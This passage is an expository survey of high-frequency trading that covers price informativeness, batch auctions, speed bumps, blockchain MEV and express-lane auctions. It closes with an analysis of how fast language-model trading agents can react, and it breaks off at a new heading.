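Small and large investors can have different but equally accurate views of high-frequency trading (HFT). In the United States, HFT's share of trading grew from about 21% to 56% between 2005 and 2010. According to figures that van Kervel and Menkveld collected, the half-spread, a fair measure of a small investor's cost, was 4 basis points in both years, while institutions' implementation shortfall rose from 15 to 20 basis points. Because the financial crisis occurred during this period, the comparison proves little about HFT, but it shows that the two costs need not move together. Menkveld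 (2015), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, concluded that the debate should shift from the spread to what investors ultimately pay.

### Less reward for research

Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out that a company's new product is selling badly, and an investor could make $80,000 by trading on the discovery. If back-runners notice the investor's trades and take half the profit, the investor would lose $10,000 overall, and so doesn't do the research. HFT firms still update their quotes within microseconds of public announcements, but the price doesn't reflect the bad sales until the company reports them.

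In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) tested whether algorithmic trading leads investors to gather less information before earnings reports, using trading data for 54,879 stock-quarter pairs. The study compared the price change before each report with the change when it came out. If a share rises by 10% in total and 7 percentage points of that rise come before the report, investors had already worked out most of the news. When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices contained 9 to 13% less of the coming information, up to a month before the report.

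An SEC experiment supports the same conclusion. It widened the tick from one cent to five for randomly chosen smaller companies. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) found that algorithmic trading in those shares fell by about 11%. Prices before earnings reports became better predictors of the results, and more people visited the SEC's website to read the companies' filings. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of stocks that differ in many ways. But a wider tick also raises the cost of an immediate trade and, as Yao and Ye found, attracts HFT firms that queue to provide liquidity. The gain in research may therefore have come from less sniping and order anticipation while fast quoting continued.

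The estimated loss is larger over longer periods. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, studied 18 stock exchanges. HFT began on 13 at different times, and rules, taxes or fees kept it off the other five. They measured how well share prices predicted companies' cash flows one to five years later. After HFT began, this measure fell by at least half a standard deviation for horizons of two years or more, and by 0.71 standard deviations at five years. Mutual funds also held portfolios closer to the overall market, as one would expect if they did less research on individual companies.

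Gider and colleagues studied only eighteen exchanges and had to infer most starting dates from jumps in cancellations or falls in trade size. Their checks make the growth of index funds and changes in the mix of listed companies less likely explanations. Still, the sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction.

A market with less research can also have narrower spreads. In the earlier example of Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, 20 informed customers in every 100 produced a half-spread of 20 cents. If ten of them give up research and trade for ordinary reasons instead, the half-spread falls to 10 cents, and the dealer learns half as much from each purchase. Gider and colleagues cite a model by Baldauf and Mollner in which faster HFT firms reduce both the spread and the amount of research. There are therefore two possible explanations for the fall in price impact at the New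 York Stock Exchange. Hendershott and colleagues attribute it to programs getting better at avoiding stale quotes, which is more plausible over the few months of their experiment because investors had little time to change how much research they did. Over several years, it becomes harder to dismiss the possibility that price impact fell because investors did less research.

Selling fast data may have a similar effect. Easley, O'Hara and Yang (2016), in *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets*, modelled a market in which some traders buy price data that others don't see. In that market, there was less research into companies and raising capital cost more than in a market where everyone sees prices.

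### Foreknowledge and discovery

A trader can profit from information that benefits nobody else. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge of something that will become known anyway from the discovery of something that would otherwise stay hidden.

In a village that has already planted its wheat, a farmer who learns early that the harvest will be bad can buy grain cheaply from the neighbours and gain what they lose. If the whole village learned early, it would still have the same amount of grain. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community should pay nothing for the knowledge, although any one member might pay a lot. Knowledge of a better kind of wheat is different because it leads to more grain. Foreknowledge of the harvest can also help the village if it comes in time to plant something else.

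Seeing the price jump in Chicago gives a trader a few milliseconds of advance knowledge. In that time, no company can change an investment plan, and very few ordinary investors trade. If a fund trades 10 million shares in a six-and-a-half-hour day, an average of 1.7 shares change hands every four milliseconds. If the price were five cents out of date for that long, about nine cents would pass from traders on one side to traders on the other. Trading is busier just after news, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to match the $45 that a sniper gains from Mara's quote. In Shkilko and Sokolov's study, trading became cheaper when rain delayed the Chicago prices by about two milliseconds.

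Price corrections that come a few seconds sooner may be worth more. An institution saves money if it sells at 9.98 instead of 9.96 because a fast firm bought during a temporary dip. But even Brogaard and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable to HFT, write that the welfare gain may be small or negative if the information was about to become public anyway. They add that this isn't certain, because competition between fast firms may be how such information becomes public, in which case somebody else would have to do the work if the fast firms left.

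The same standard weakens part of the case against fast trading. Society may lose little if investors stop trying to work out a company's quarterly earnings a month early, because its managers already know them and everyone else will within weeks. The decline that Gider and colleagues found at horizons of up to five years matters more. Investors who study a company's prospects sometimes learn things its managers don't know, and prices that reflect such findings help direct money to better projects. If fast trading discourages that work, faster quotes don't make up for the loss.

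### When information gets cheaper

Companies' earnings announcements still contain a lot of information that share prices don't yet reflect. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that these announcements almost always make the company's share price jump, and often move other companies' shares too. Most announcements come after the main trading session, when prices are hard to measure accurately. A fast jump shows that traders can react to published news, but not how hard anyone tried to find out the news beforehand.

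Machine learning makes some information about companies cheaper to gather, because a program can read thousands of filings and news reports. Gider and colleagues cite a model by Dugast and Foucault in which this can make prices less informative. If rough information becomes cheap enough, investors buy less of the accurate kind, which takes longer to produce.

*(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) raises a different concern. In its model, traders submit schedules of limit orders and choose how much private information to acquire. As information gets cheaper, they acquire more than is good for the market as a whole and trade too heavily on it. The two models predict different mistakes by investors, so the effect of AI on prices probably depends on whether it replaces careful research or helps people do more of it.

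Pavan and colleagues show that, except in special cases, no policy based only on the asset's price and each trader's own volume, such as a tax to curb excessive trading, can correct both traders' spending on information and their trading. A policy can correct both if the authorities can verify what traders spend on information, or if the tax also depends on total trading volume.

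## Exchange rules that change the value of speed

When the futures price jumped in Chicago, Mara's cancel request and her four rivals' orders reached the exchange at almost the same moment, and the rival whose order arrived first gained $45. An exchange could instead collect messages briefly and give the trade to whoever offers the best price, delay some messages so that Mara can cancel in time, or sell first place to the highest bidder.

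| Rule | What decides the contest | Who ends up with the $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | Order of arrival | The first sniper, after paying for fast equipment |
| Batch auction | Price | Mostly Mara, because the snipers bid against each other |
| Delay for orders that take quotes | Mara's head start | Mara, if she reacts within the delay |
| Auction of priority | Payment | Mostly the seller of the priority |

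### A batch auction in numbers

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders during each interval without showing them to anyone. At the end it adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two totals cross. Everyone who trades pays or receives that price.

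Mara would normally have plenty of time to cancel. Suppose, however, that her cancel fails, so that she still offers 1,000 shares at 500.01 when the midpoint should be 500.055. The auction then contains these orders:

- Mara offers 1,000 shares at 500.01.
- Otto, another market maker, has updated his quote and offers 1,000 shares at 500.06.
- Four snipers each bid for 1,000 shares at 500.05, the highest price that still leaves them a profit.
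- An investor wants 200 shares and will pay up to 500.10.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| 500.01 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 500.05 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 500.06 | 200 | 2,000 |

Demand exceeds supply at every price up to 500.05 and falls below it at 500.06, so the auction clears at 500.05. The investor bid more than that and gets all 200 shares. The four snipers share the other 800 equally, regardless of who ordered first. Measured against the new midpoint, Mara loses half a cent per share, or $5 in total, and each sniper gains $1.

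A sniper who bid 500.02, hoping for a larger profit, would have bought nothing. In continuous trading, all four snipers could try to buy at Mara's old price, and the trade would go to whoever was first in the exchange's queue. In the auction, a sniper can beat the others only by offering her a higher price.

### When a head start still pays

Suppose Mara's rivals are 50 microseconds faster than she is. In an auction, this lead matters only if news arrives in the last moments, when they can still get a message in and she can't. If the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, this is the case for one price jump in 2,000. The table shows how often other leads would matter.

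| Speed lead | Auction every millisecond | Auction every 100 milliseconds | Auction every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 5% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 3 milliseconds, the saving from Spread Networks' cable | 100% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 50 milliseconds, the reported lead from Truth API | 100% | 50% | 1% |

In the earlier example with five firms, the prize for sniping was 4.5 cents a minute. If a speed lead mattered after only one jump in 2,000, it would be worth at most about 0.002 cents a minute, too little to pay for much equipment. But a tenth of a second is too short to do much about paid early access to news.

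Firms must not see each other's orders while the exchange collects them. Otherwise they would wait until the last possible microsecond, look at what others had sent and race to respond.

The London data imply that ending sniping would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. With periodic auctions, however, investors would wait half an interval on average. For an investor willing to pay one cent per share to avoid a minute's wait, this delay would cost less than a thousandth of a cent per share with auctions every tenth of a second, and about 0.04 cents with auctions every five seconds. Prices also go stale between auctions because there are no trades to reveal new information. Aldridge's survey describes the total cost as U-shaped because very short intervals leave some sniping and long ones delay price discovery.

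Batching orders may also help when traders fear that others are better informed. The survey cites a 1992 paper by Madhavan in which pooling orders keeps a market open when informed traders would have shut a continuous one, as they do in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took a given sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. One-second auctions produced nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, and one-minute auctions made price crashes significantly less severe. This suggests that short batches would disturb ordinary trading very little. But the test held the orders fixed, and the argument for batches is that traders would change the orders they send. Ge and Yang (2025), in *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction*, let traders adapt in a theoretical model and found that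 batches improve liquidity but increase volatility.

### How often a market should trade

*What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (Du and Zhu, 2016) studies how quickly shares reach the people who value them most. In the model, a fixed number of large traders trade in a series of auctions and know that their own orders move the price.

A trader with 10,000 shares to sell will offer a large part of them if the next auction is an hour away, but only a few if it is a millisecond away. Frequent auctions therefore mean more trades but smaller ones, and Du and Zhu proved that the extra auctions don't make up for the smaller trades. In their model, the only benefit of more frequent trading is a faster response to news.

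If news comes on a schedule and the traders start out alike, the best arrangement is one auction for each announcement. If news comes at random, the market should hold auctions more often than news arrives, so that nobody has to wait long after a surprise. The best number of auctions per minute is always higher than

(n × α / 2 − 1/3) × μ

where n is the number of traders and μ is the average number of news items per minute. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as adverse selection gets worse. With 200 traders, an α of 0.5 and one news item a minute, the formula gives about 50 auctions a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. With 20 traders, it gives one about every 13 seconds.

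Du and Zhu also fitted the model to four heavily traded US futures and 146 stocks. For the futures and half of the stocks, the best frequency ranged from a few to a few thousand auctions per second. For stocks with few investors or little news, mostly those of small companies, it was one auction every few seconds or minutes. Du and Zhu trust only the order of magnitude of these figures.

The model leaves out sniping and firms' spending on speed, both of which would favour slower trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest ten auctions a second, which is within the model's range for active securities. But if the right frequency for S&P 500 futures were a thousand auctions a second, a 50-microsecond lead would still matter after one jump in 20. The two goals therefore conflict most in very active markets, where mechanical arbitrage is also most common.

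In Du and Zhu's earlier draft, *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*, fast traders want the highest trading frequency the technology allows, while slow traders tend to want a lower one.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran on batch auctions for years. Between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading.

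Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies before and after the switch. Because the pandemic was disrupting markets at the same time, they compared the changes with those in South Korean stocks. South Korea's market is of similar size, and its government responded to the pandemic similarly. They also repeated the analysis with periods further from March 2020.

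Adverse selection rose substantially in Taiwan, as the sniping model predicts. The part of the spread that liquidity providers keep fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. In the least traded third of the stocks, the two changes cancelled out. Some measures of how accurately prices reflected information improved, others got worse and the rest stayed the same.

Two other analyses are more favourable to continuous trading. Lee and colleagues (2026) also found significantly better liquidity in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, and an unusual rise in their prices. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer, with four to five times as many in the most liquid stocks. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in how exchanges work.

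The results for small companies need not conflict with those of Indriawan and colleagues, who sampled only large ones. The results for large companies do conflict, which may be partly due to measurement. An auction has no standing bid and ask, so Indriawan and colleagues used the best orders left unfilled after each auction instead. Their evidence for large stocks is still the more convincing because it includes a comparison with Korea.

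Du and Zhu's model suggests the opposite pattern, with small companies gaining the least from faster trading. But it measures how well shares reach the people who want them, which none of the Taiwan studies measures directly.

The old auctions in Taiwan were also 50 times as long as those Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. Shortening them from five seconds to a tenth of a second would have removed 98% of the waiting time and still left very little reason to race. Nobody can tell from the 2020 switch to continuous trading how auctions that short would have compared.

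### Europe's periodic auctions

In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading in the same shares. They grew after MiFID II, the European Union's main law on trading venues, limited trading in dark pools. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on frequent batch auctions under MiFID II* (2019) lists four characteristics that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) identified in these auctions: they show little information before a trade, are short, set a price between the best bid and ask, and let a firm's own orders match each other.

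Periodic auctions mostly take their prices from other markets. According to Aldridge's summary of ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), 99.9% of orders followed a reference price from elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market. ESMA proposed to stop treating auctions that trade only at the midpoint as places where prices form. It also wanted every system to notify participants when an auction has started.

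These auctions therefore work more like dark pools than like the auctions Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. An order that follows the midpoint gets its price from exchanges where firms still compete on speed, and a market maker on those exchanges still needs to be fast. The growth of these auctions shows that investors like to trade at the midpoint without displaying their orders, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the whole market traded in batches.

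### A ranking that puts batches last

Even a batch auction that stops the race for speed may not be the best market for investors. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) compares an exchange with a visible order book, a dark pool and a batch auction. In its model, traders differ in how much they value a share and how much they dislike waiting. The measure of each market is the traders' total gains from trading, minus waiting and transaction costs. Prices don't affect this total, because anything extra a buyer pays goes to the seller.

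| | Welfare in the simulation | Traders who take part |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pool | 0.282 | 46.1% |
| Visible order book | 0.241 | 43.6% |
| Batch auction | 0.159 | 39.9% |

The dark pool ranks first because its traders can't see the queue. On the visible exchange, some traders delay their orders until the book looks better and others rush to get a place, and both behaviors are wasteful and add nothing to the total gain. The batch auction ranks last because even the most impatient traders have to wait, and because the risk of unfilled orders discourages people from taking part.

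The ranking holds if traders arrive at a moderate rate, their valuations don't differ too much and the dark pool reports its trades quickly. When fewer than about 2.5 traders arrive per second, the batch auction beats the visible exchange, because collecting orders makes it easier to find a trading partner.

The large gap between the last two rows depends on a very high cost of waiting. The share in the simulation is worth about 100, the auctions are one second apart, and an average trader loses 0.5 for every second of delay. At that rate, someone with a $10,000 order would give up $50 to trade one second sooner. The average wait of half a second costs 25 basis points, about eight times what traders in London paid to trade immediately. When the simulated auctions are ten times as frequent, the batch auction performs slightly better than the visible exchange.

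The model also has no price jumps that leave quotes stale, so it has no snipers and no spending on speed. Aldridge acknowledges that the case for batches depends on whether ending the speed race is worth more than the costs found in the simulation. The omission also makes the dark pool look better, since records from real pools show HFT firms trading there at stale prices. A dark pool also needs visible exchanges to supply its reference price.

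### Delays for everyone and delays for some

A speed bump delays incoming messages but leaves the order book and its priority rules in place, unlike batching, which changes how a market forms its prices. The best-known example is the US exchange IEX, which holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, as described in Aldridge's survey.

An equal delay for everyone wouldn't have helped Mara. If a rival's order reaches the exchange ten microseconds before her cancellation, it is still ten microseconds ahead after both have waited. The delay protects only orders whose price the exchange itself updates.

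Suppose a seller on IEX offers shares at the midpoint between the best bid and ask across all exchanges. Prices elsewhere then rise, moving the midpoint from 10.01 to 10.05. A sniper who sees this first sends an order to buy at 10.01. IEX delays the sniper's order but not the prices it receives from other exchanges, so it raises the seller's price to 10.05 before the order arrives. This stops the sniper from buying at the old price, which fast firms can do in dark pools with slow reference prices.

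In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to give visible orders a similar protection. A trader who places a "discretionary limit" order lets IEX move it to a less generous price whenever a formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022.

Other exchanges delay only some messages. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds. It exempted orders above a minimum size that could only add to the book, so their owners could also cancel them without delay. Under such a rule, Mara has at least a millisecond to withdraw her quote before any sniper can reach it, even if the snipers are faster than she is.

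The objection is that she can also use this time to avoid trading with ordinary investors. Suppose 500 shares are on offer at 10.02 on an exchange without a delay and another 500 at the same price on an exchange like Alpha. A broker who needs 1,000 shares sends both orders at once.

1. The first order buys 500 shares immediately, and the trade appears on the public feed.
2. The second order is still waiting out the delay.
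3. The market maker on the second exchange sees the trade, guesses that a large buyer is at work and cancels.
4. The second order comes out of the delay and finds nothing at 10.02.

The broker might try to send the second order earlier, so that both arrive in the book together. Alpha's random delay makes this hard to time.

Quotes that fade in this way are a particular problem under a trade-through rule, because brokers must take account of a price that may disappear when they try to trade at it. Canadian regulators responded by ending the protection that Canada's rule gave Alpha's quotes.

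Two studies of Alpha reached different conclusions. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast liquidity providers there used the delay to avoid large orders spread over several exchanges, at the expense of the rest of the market. Anderson, Andrews, Devani and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada paper, found no evidence that trading costs changed market-wide. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so neither result can be attributed to the delay alone. Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that quotes fade than that fading makes trading more expensive for everyone.

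In February 2020, the SEC rejected a similar plan from Cboe, a US exchange operator, to add a four-millisecond delay to orders that trade against existing quotes on its EDGA exchange. The SEC concluded that Cboe hadn't shown that treating these orders differently was fair. Eurex had introduced this kind of delay for some of its options in 2019.

### Letting a builder choose the order

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so it also handles trades in batches. But a person or firm decides the order of the trades within each batch, and that order affects the price.

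According to Aldridge's survey, a transaction first waits in a public list, the mempool. A specialised firm, the block builder, selects transactions and arranges them into a block. A validator, who has put up money as a guarantee of good behaviour, then proposes the block to the rest of the network. Builders compete by offering validators money to choose their block.

Many trades on Ethereum are with an automated market maker, a program that trades from a pool of two assets. The usual kind keeps the product of the two quantities constant. A pool with 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 200,000 dollars in digital form has a product of 20 million and a price of 2,000 dollars per ether. Without fees, a buyer who pays in 10,000 dollars raises the dollar side to 210,000. The ether side has to fall to 20,000,000 ÷ 210,000, or 95.24, so the buyer gets 4.76 ether.

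Everyone can see this purchase in the mempool before it happens. A builder can place two trades around it:

| Order in the block | Trade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | The builder pays in 10,000 dollars | Receives 4.76 ether |
| Second | The user pays in 10,000 dollars | Receives 4.33 ether |
| Third | The builder sells 4.76 ether | Receives about 10,950 dollars |

The builder gains about 950 dollars and the user gets 9% less ether. This is called a sandwich attack. Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept, but an attacker can push the price right up to that limit. The trade in this example is very large for the pool, to make the effect visible. For small trades, network fees are the main cost, according to research by Adams and colleagues cited in Aldridge's survey.

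Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to whoever decides which transactions go into a block and in what order. It includes profits from sandwich attacks, from arbitrage between pools and other markets, and from closing out loans whose collateral has lost value. Traders who don't build blocks can compete for it by paying a builder for a good place in the block.

The survey compares Ethereum's blocks with the auctions of Budish, Cramton and Shim and finds that batching has the opposite effect in Ethereum because its blocks lack two features of those auctions, a single price for all trades and hidden orders. If all three trades in the table had the same price, the builder would have bought and sold at that price and gained nothing. If the builder couldn't read the user's order, it couldn't have placed its own trades just before and after it.

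### What a pool loses to arbitrage

A pool can't cancel a stale quote because its price changes only when someone trades with it. After every price move elsewhere, an arbitrageur can therefore buy from the pool below the market price or sell to it above the market price.

Suppose ether rises from 2,000 to 2,100 dollars on other markets. An arbitrageur buys 2.41 ether from the pool for 4,939 dollars, which raises the pool's price to 2,100 dollars as well. That ether is worth 5,061 dollars elsewhere, so the arbitrageur gains 122 dollars and the pool's owners, its liquidity providers, miss out on the same amount.

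Milionis, Moallemi, Roughgarden and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, turn this into a general formula. They compare the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at current market prices. The pool falls behind by

loss per day = ½ × σ² × P² × |dx/dP|

where σ is the daily volatility of the price P, and |dx/dP| is the amount of the asset that the pool sells for each dollar the price rises. For a pool that keeps the product constant, this simplifies to

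loss per day = pool value × σ² / 8

With a daily volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.0025 ÷ 8, or about 0.03% of the pool's value a day. The pool in the example is worth 400,000 dollars and loses an average of 125 dollars a day, close to the loss from the single jump. With a fee of 0.3%, it needs about 42,000 dollars of trading a day from ordinary customers, roughly a tenth of the pool's value, to cover this loss.

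Doubling the volatility quadruples the pool's loss, because the arbitrageur trades twice as much and gains twice as much on each unit. The formula does not include the arbitrageurs' speed, just as the half-spread in the sniping model did not depend on the firms' speed. It assumes that arbitrageurs trade continuously and pay no fees. With a fee, they ignore small price gaps and pay the pool when they close larger ones, so actual losses are lower.

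Batching can also help a pool. Canidio and Fritsch (2023), in *Arbitrageurs' profits, LVR, and sandwich attacks*, designed a pool that gives every trade in a block the same price, equal to the pool's own price after all those trades. Arbitrageurs then compete until that price matches the outside market, which leaves them no profit. Sandwich attacks don't work either, for the reason given above.

### Auctioning a head start

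Arbitrum is a faster network built on top of Ethereum. Its sequencer, the single computer that processes transactions, originally took them in order of arrival, which encouraged the same kind of race as on a stock exchange. In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a time advantage.

Every minute, bidders submit sealed bids for an "express lane" during the following minute. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The sequencer handles the winner's transactions immediately and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The winner can't see or rearrange other people's pending transactions, which makes sandwich attacks much harder than for a builder on Ethereum.

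Suppose three firms expect the lane to earn them an extra $30, $22 and $10 in the next minute. Each bids the amount it expects to earn and has no reason to bid more or less, since the price the winner pays depends only on the other firms' bids. The first firm wins, pays the second-highest bid of $22 and keeps $8. Most of the arbitrage profit goes to the organisation that runs the network instead of to the makers of fast equipment, and society saves the cost of the equipment.

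The pools and market makers on the other side of the trades gain nothing from this. They still lose to arbitrage unless they buy the lane themselves, and those losses lead to wider spreads or lower returns.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) examines the first few months of the express-lane auctions. Two bidders won more than 90% of the auctions, and competition and revenue declined over time. About 22% of express-lane transactions failed, which suggests that the winners were still sending many speculative orders. An auction collects the full value of priority only if at least two bidders can use it about equally well.

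### Why exchanges keep the race

An exchange that introduced batches may not attract customers from other exchanges, even if batches made trading cheaper. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. Traders can buy the same share on any exchange, so competition keeps trading fees very low. But each exchange is the only seller of fast connections to its own computers and of its direct data feed. Firms need these to compete in races on that exchange, so exchanges receive part of the profits from latency arbitrage.

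In this invented example, two exchanges each earn $50 million a year, almost all of it from selling speed. The table shows what one of them would earn, in millions of dollars.

| | The rival stays continuous | The rival adopts batches |
|---|---|---|
| Stay continuous | 50 | 10 |
| Adopt batches | 80 | 15 |

An exchange that switched alone would win business with cheaper trading and could charge a fee for it. Its rival's income would fall to 10, so the rival would copy the change. Both would then offer the same thing, compete their fees down again and earn 15, with no speed left to sell. Two exchanges that foresee this have good reason to keep their current rules, even though investors would be better off with the new ones. A newcomer has no speed revenue to lose, but it must pay for the launch and for regulatory approval, and established exchanges can copy it if it succeeds. Budish, Lee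 and Shim therefore consider a temporary exclusive right for the first exchange to adopt a new design.

Exchanges may also have a financial incentive to prefer continuous trading, because they earn more when volume is higher. Volume in Taiwan rose after the switch to continuous trading, and Indriawan and colleagues say this was probably because of latency arbitrage. They also note that in 2021 Cboe became the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions, but it chose one of its smaller exchanges for them and planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

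### The rules in the United States and Europe

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires exchanges to batch orders or slow them down. In December 2022 the SEC proposed requiring dealers to expose certain orders from individual investors to an auction before filling the orders themselves. Aldridge's survey reports that the SEC withdrew this proposal in June 2025, along with a proposed rule on getting customers the best price.

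The SEC's proposal of June 2026 to abolish the trade-through rule would matter more for speed bumps. Since 2016 the SEC has accepted that the rule can protect a quote despite a very short delay, and IEX relies on this. Without the rule, no quote would be protected, so exchanges with longer delays would no longer raise the problem of protected quotes that fade. Brokers could avoid an exchange whose prices tend to disappear. But a new exchange that trades in batches and offers better prices would also lose the rule's help in attracting orders, and would depend on brokers' general duty to look for good prices.

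In the European Union, ESMA opened a wider review on 30 April 2026. Aldridge reports that its call for evidence documents a shift between 2022 and 2025 from continuous trading on public order books to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and dealers who fill orders themselves. ESMA asked whether the rules need to change to restore efficient price formation. If fewer trades take place in the continuous market, the auctions that copy its midpoint will depend on prices supported by less trading.

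## Where AI agents can and cannot compete on speed

Mara's program follows a fixed rule that cancels the old quote if the futures jump. A language-model agent uses a large language model to read information and choose its trades. It can respond to news that no simple rule covers, but it is far slower.

### Reaction times on one scale

| Event | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest firms' own machines respond at Eurex | At most about 43 nanoseconds | Measured |
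| A small neural network makes a prediction | About 40 nanoseconds | Calculated example |
| The winner of a London race beats the first loser | Most often 5 to 10 microseconds | Measured in 2015 |
| A large language model writes one token | About 1 millisecond | Calculated example |
| The model writes a decision of 200 tokens | About 0.2 seconds | Calculated example |
| An agent makes five such calls and looks something up each time | 3 to 4 seconds | Calculated example |
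| Live language-model agents wait between decisions | 5 minutes to 4 hours | Reported in 2026 |

A neural network turns inputs into a prediction through many multiplications. Suppose a small one needs 10,000 of them, and a trading chip can do 1,000 at once in steps of four nanoseconds. The ten steps take 40 nanoseconds, plus time to add up the results and move them through the chip. This would about double the reaction time of the fastest firms at Eurex, where a few nanoseconds can decide a race. The delay could still be worthwhile if the network helped the firm avoid unprofitable races, since 29% of the London winners had a loss ten seconds later. A firm can also avoid the delay by running the network before any news arrives and storing the answer on the chip as a simple rule, such as "buy if the futures rise by half a point".

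A language model can't be squeezed in this way. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to fetch the parameters in use from memory. Qwen3-235B, a model that thousands of live trading agents used in early 2026, uses about 22 billion parameters per token. If each parameter is one byte and the memory delivers 20 trillion bytes a second, a token takes at least 1.1 milliseconds and a short decision of 200 tokens takes at least about 0.2 seconds. That is more than 20,000 times the typical margin in a London race, and a model a hundred times faster would still take about 200 times that margin.

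Most agents search for news, check their positions and call the model again with what they found before making a decision. If each of five lookups takes half a second, the whole decision takes three to four seconds. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) ran two fleets of such agents, and the schedules in the last row come from their paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Dividing the first fleet's 70 billion tokens by its 7.5 million decisions gives about 9,300 tokens per decision, including everything the model read.

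### How long an opportunity has to last

An agent can profit from an opportunity only if

lifetime of the opportunity > wait until the agent looks + time to receive the data + time to decide + time to send the order

An opportunity usually lasts until a rival's order arrives, so its lifetime depends on the fastest competitor. The next table shows how often an agent's order would arrive in time if half of the remaining opportunities disappeared in each period. Both agents take two seconds to look at the market and get an order to it.

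| Half of the opportunities are gone after | Agent that watches all the time | Agent that looks every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 milliseconds | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 87% | 4% |
| 1 minute | 98% | 27% |
| 1 hour | Almost 100% | 97% |

The first row matches the median duration of price gaps between S&P 500 futures and the SPY fund in 2011. In the middle rows, the agent's schedule adds far more delay than its model's inference time.

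Opportunities are more likely to last for minutes when the news needs some interpretation. A language model can tell from page 40 of an earnings report that a lawsuit has become more serious, which few fast programs can do. This advantage shrinks if many firms use similar models. The opportunity then lasts about as long as those models take to answer, and an agent that needs 1.8 seconds beats one that needs two. Firms would then have a reason to pay for faster models, as they did for microwave links.

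### A slow agent that posts quotes

An agent that can't win races might try to earn the spread instead. In the earlier example with five fast firms, nine investors arrive each minute, the value jumps by five cents once a minute, and competition sets the half-spread at 0.5 cent. A slow agent quoting that half-spread earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 cents a minute from investors. Its cancellations always arrive too late, so snipers take its quote at every jump, and it loses 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 cents a minute to them. It therefore breaks even, while each fast firm makes 0.9 cent a minute.

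In the appendix of the London study, Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can supply the quotes in equilibrium. The table compares a slow firm's income from quoting with a fast firm's, in cents per minute.

| Half-spread | Slow firm | Fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The slow agent can't do better by changing its price. At 0.4 cent it loses money, and at 0.6 cent somebody else offers investors a better price and gets their trades.

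A fast firm that slightly undercuts the slow agent, at 0.49 cent, earns less than before if the slow agent responds by withdrawing. The fast firm makes about 0.8 cent from quoting but loses the chance to make another 0.9 cent by sniping the slow agent's old quote. Aquilina and colleagues assume that the slow firm does withdraw, because it has no customers left. An agent that looks at the market every five minutes would leave its quote in place, where investors would ignore it and snipers would take it after the next jump, so it would lose money.

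The model also leaves out the cost of computing each decision. Barton and colleagues ran 416 recorded trading situations through several language models. The total was $8.25 for the cheapest model, or about 2 cents a decision, and $203.61 for the most expensive, or about 49 cents a decision. An agent that reconsidered one stock's quotes every second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day would spend about $460 with the cheapest model and $11,500 with the most expensive.

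Slower firms do provide liquidity, and many firms quoting in London seem to notice slightly too late that their quotes are at risk. Per FTSE 100 stock, Aquilina and colleagues counted 173 races a day that included an attempt to cancel, and 381 when they extended the window to three milliseconds. Some of the extra cancels were probably reactions to the first trade rather than failed attempts to avoid being traded against. Even these late firms were about 70 times faster than a model that needs 0.2 seconds to respond.

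### What a slow agent can do instead

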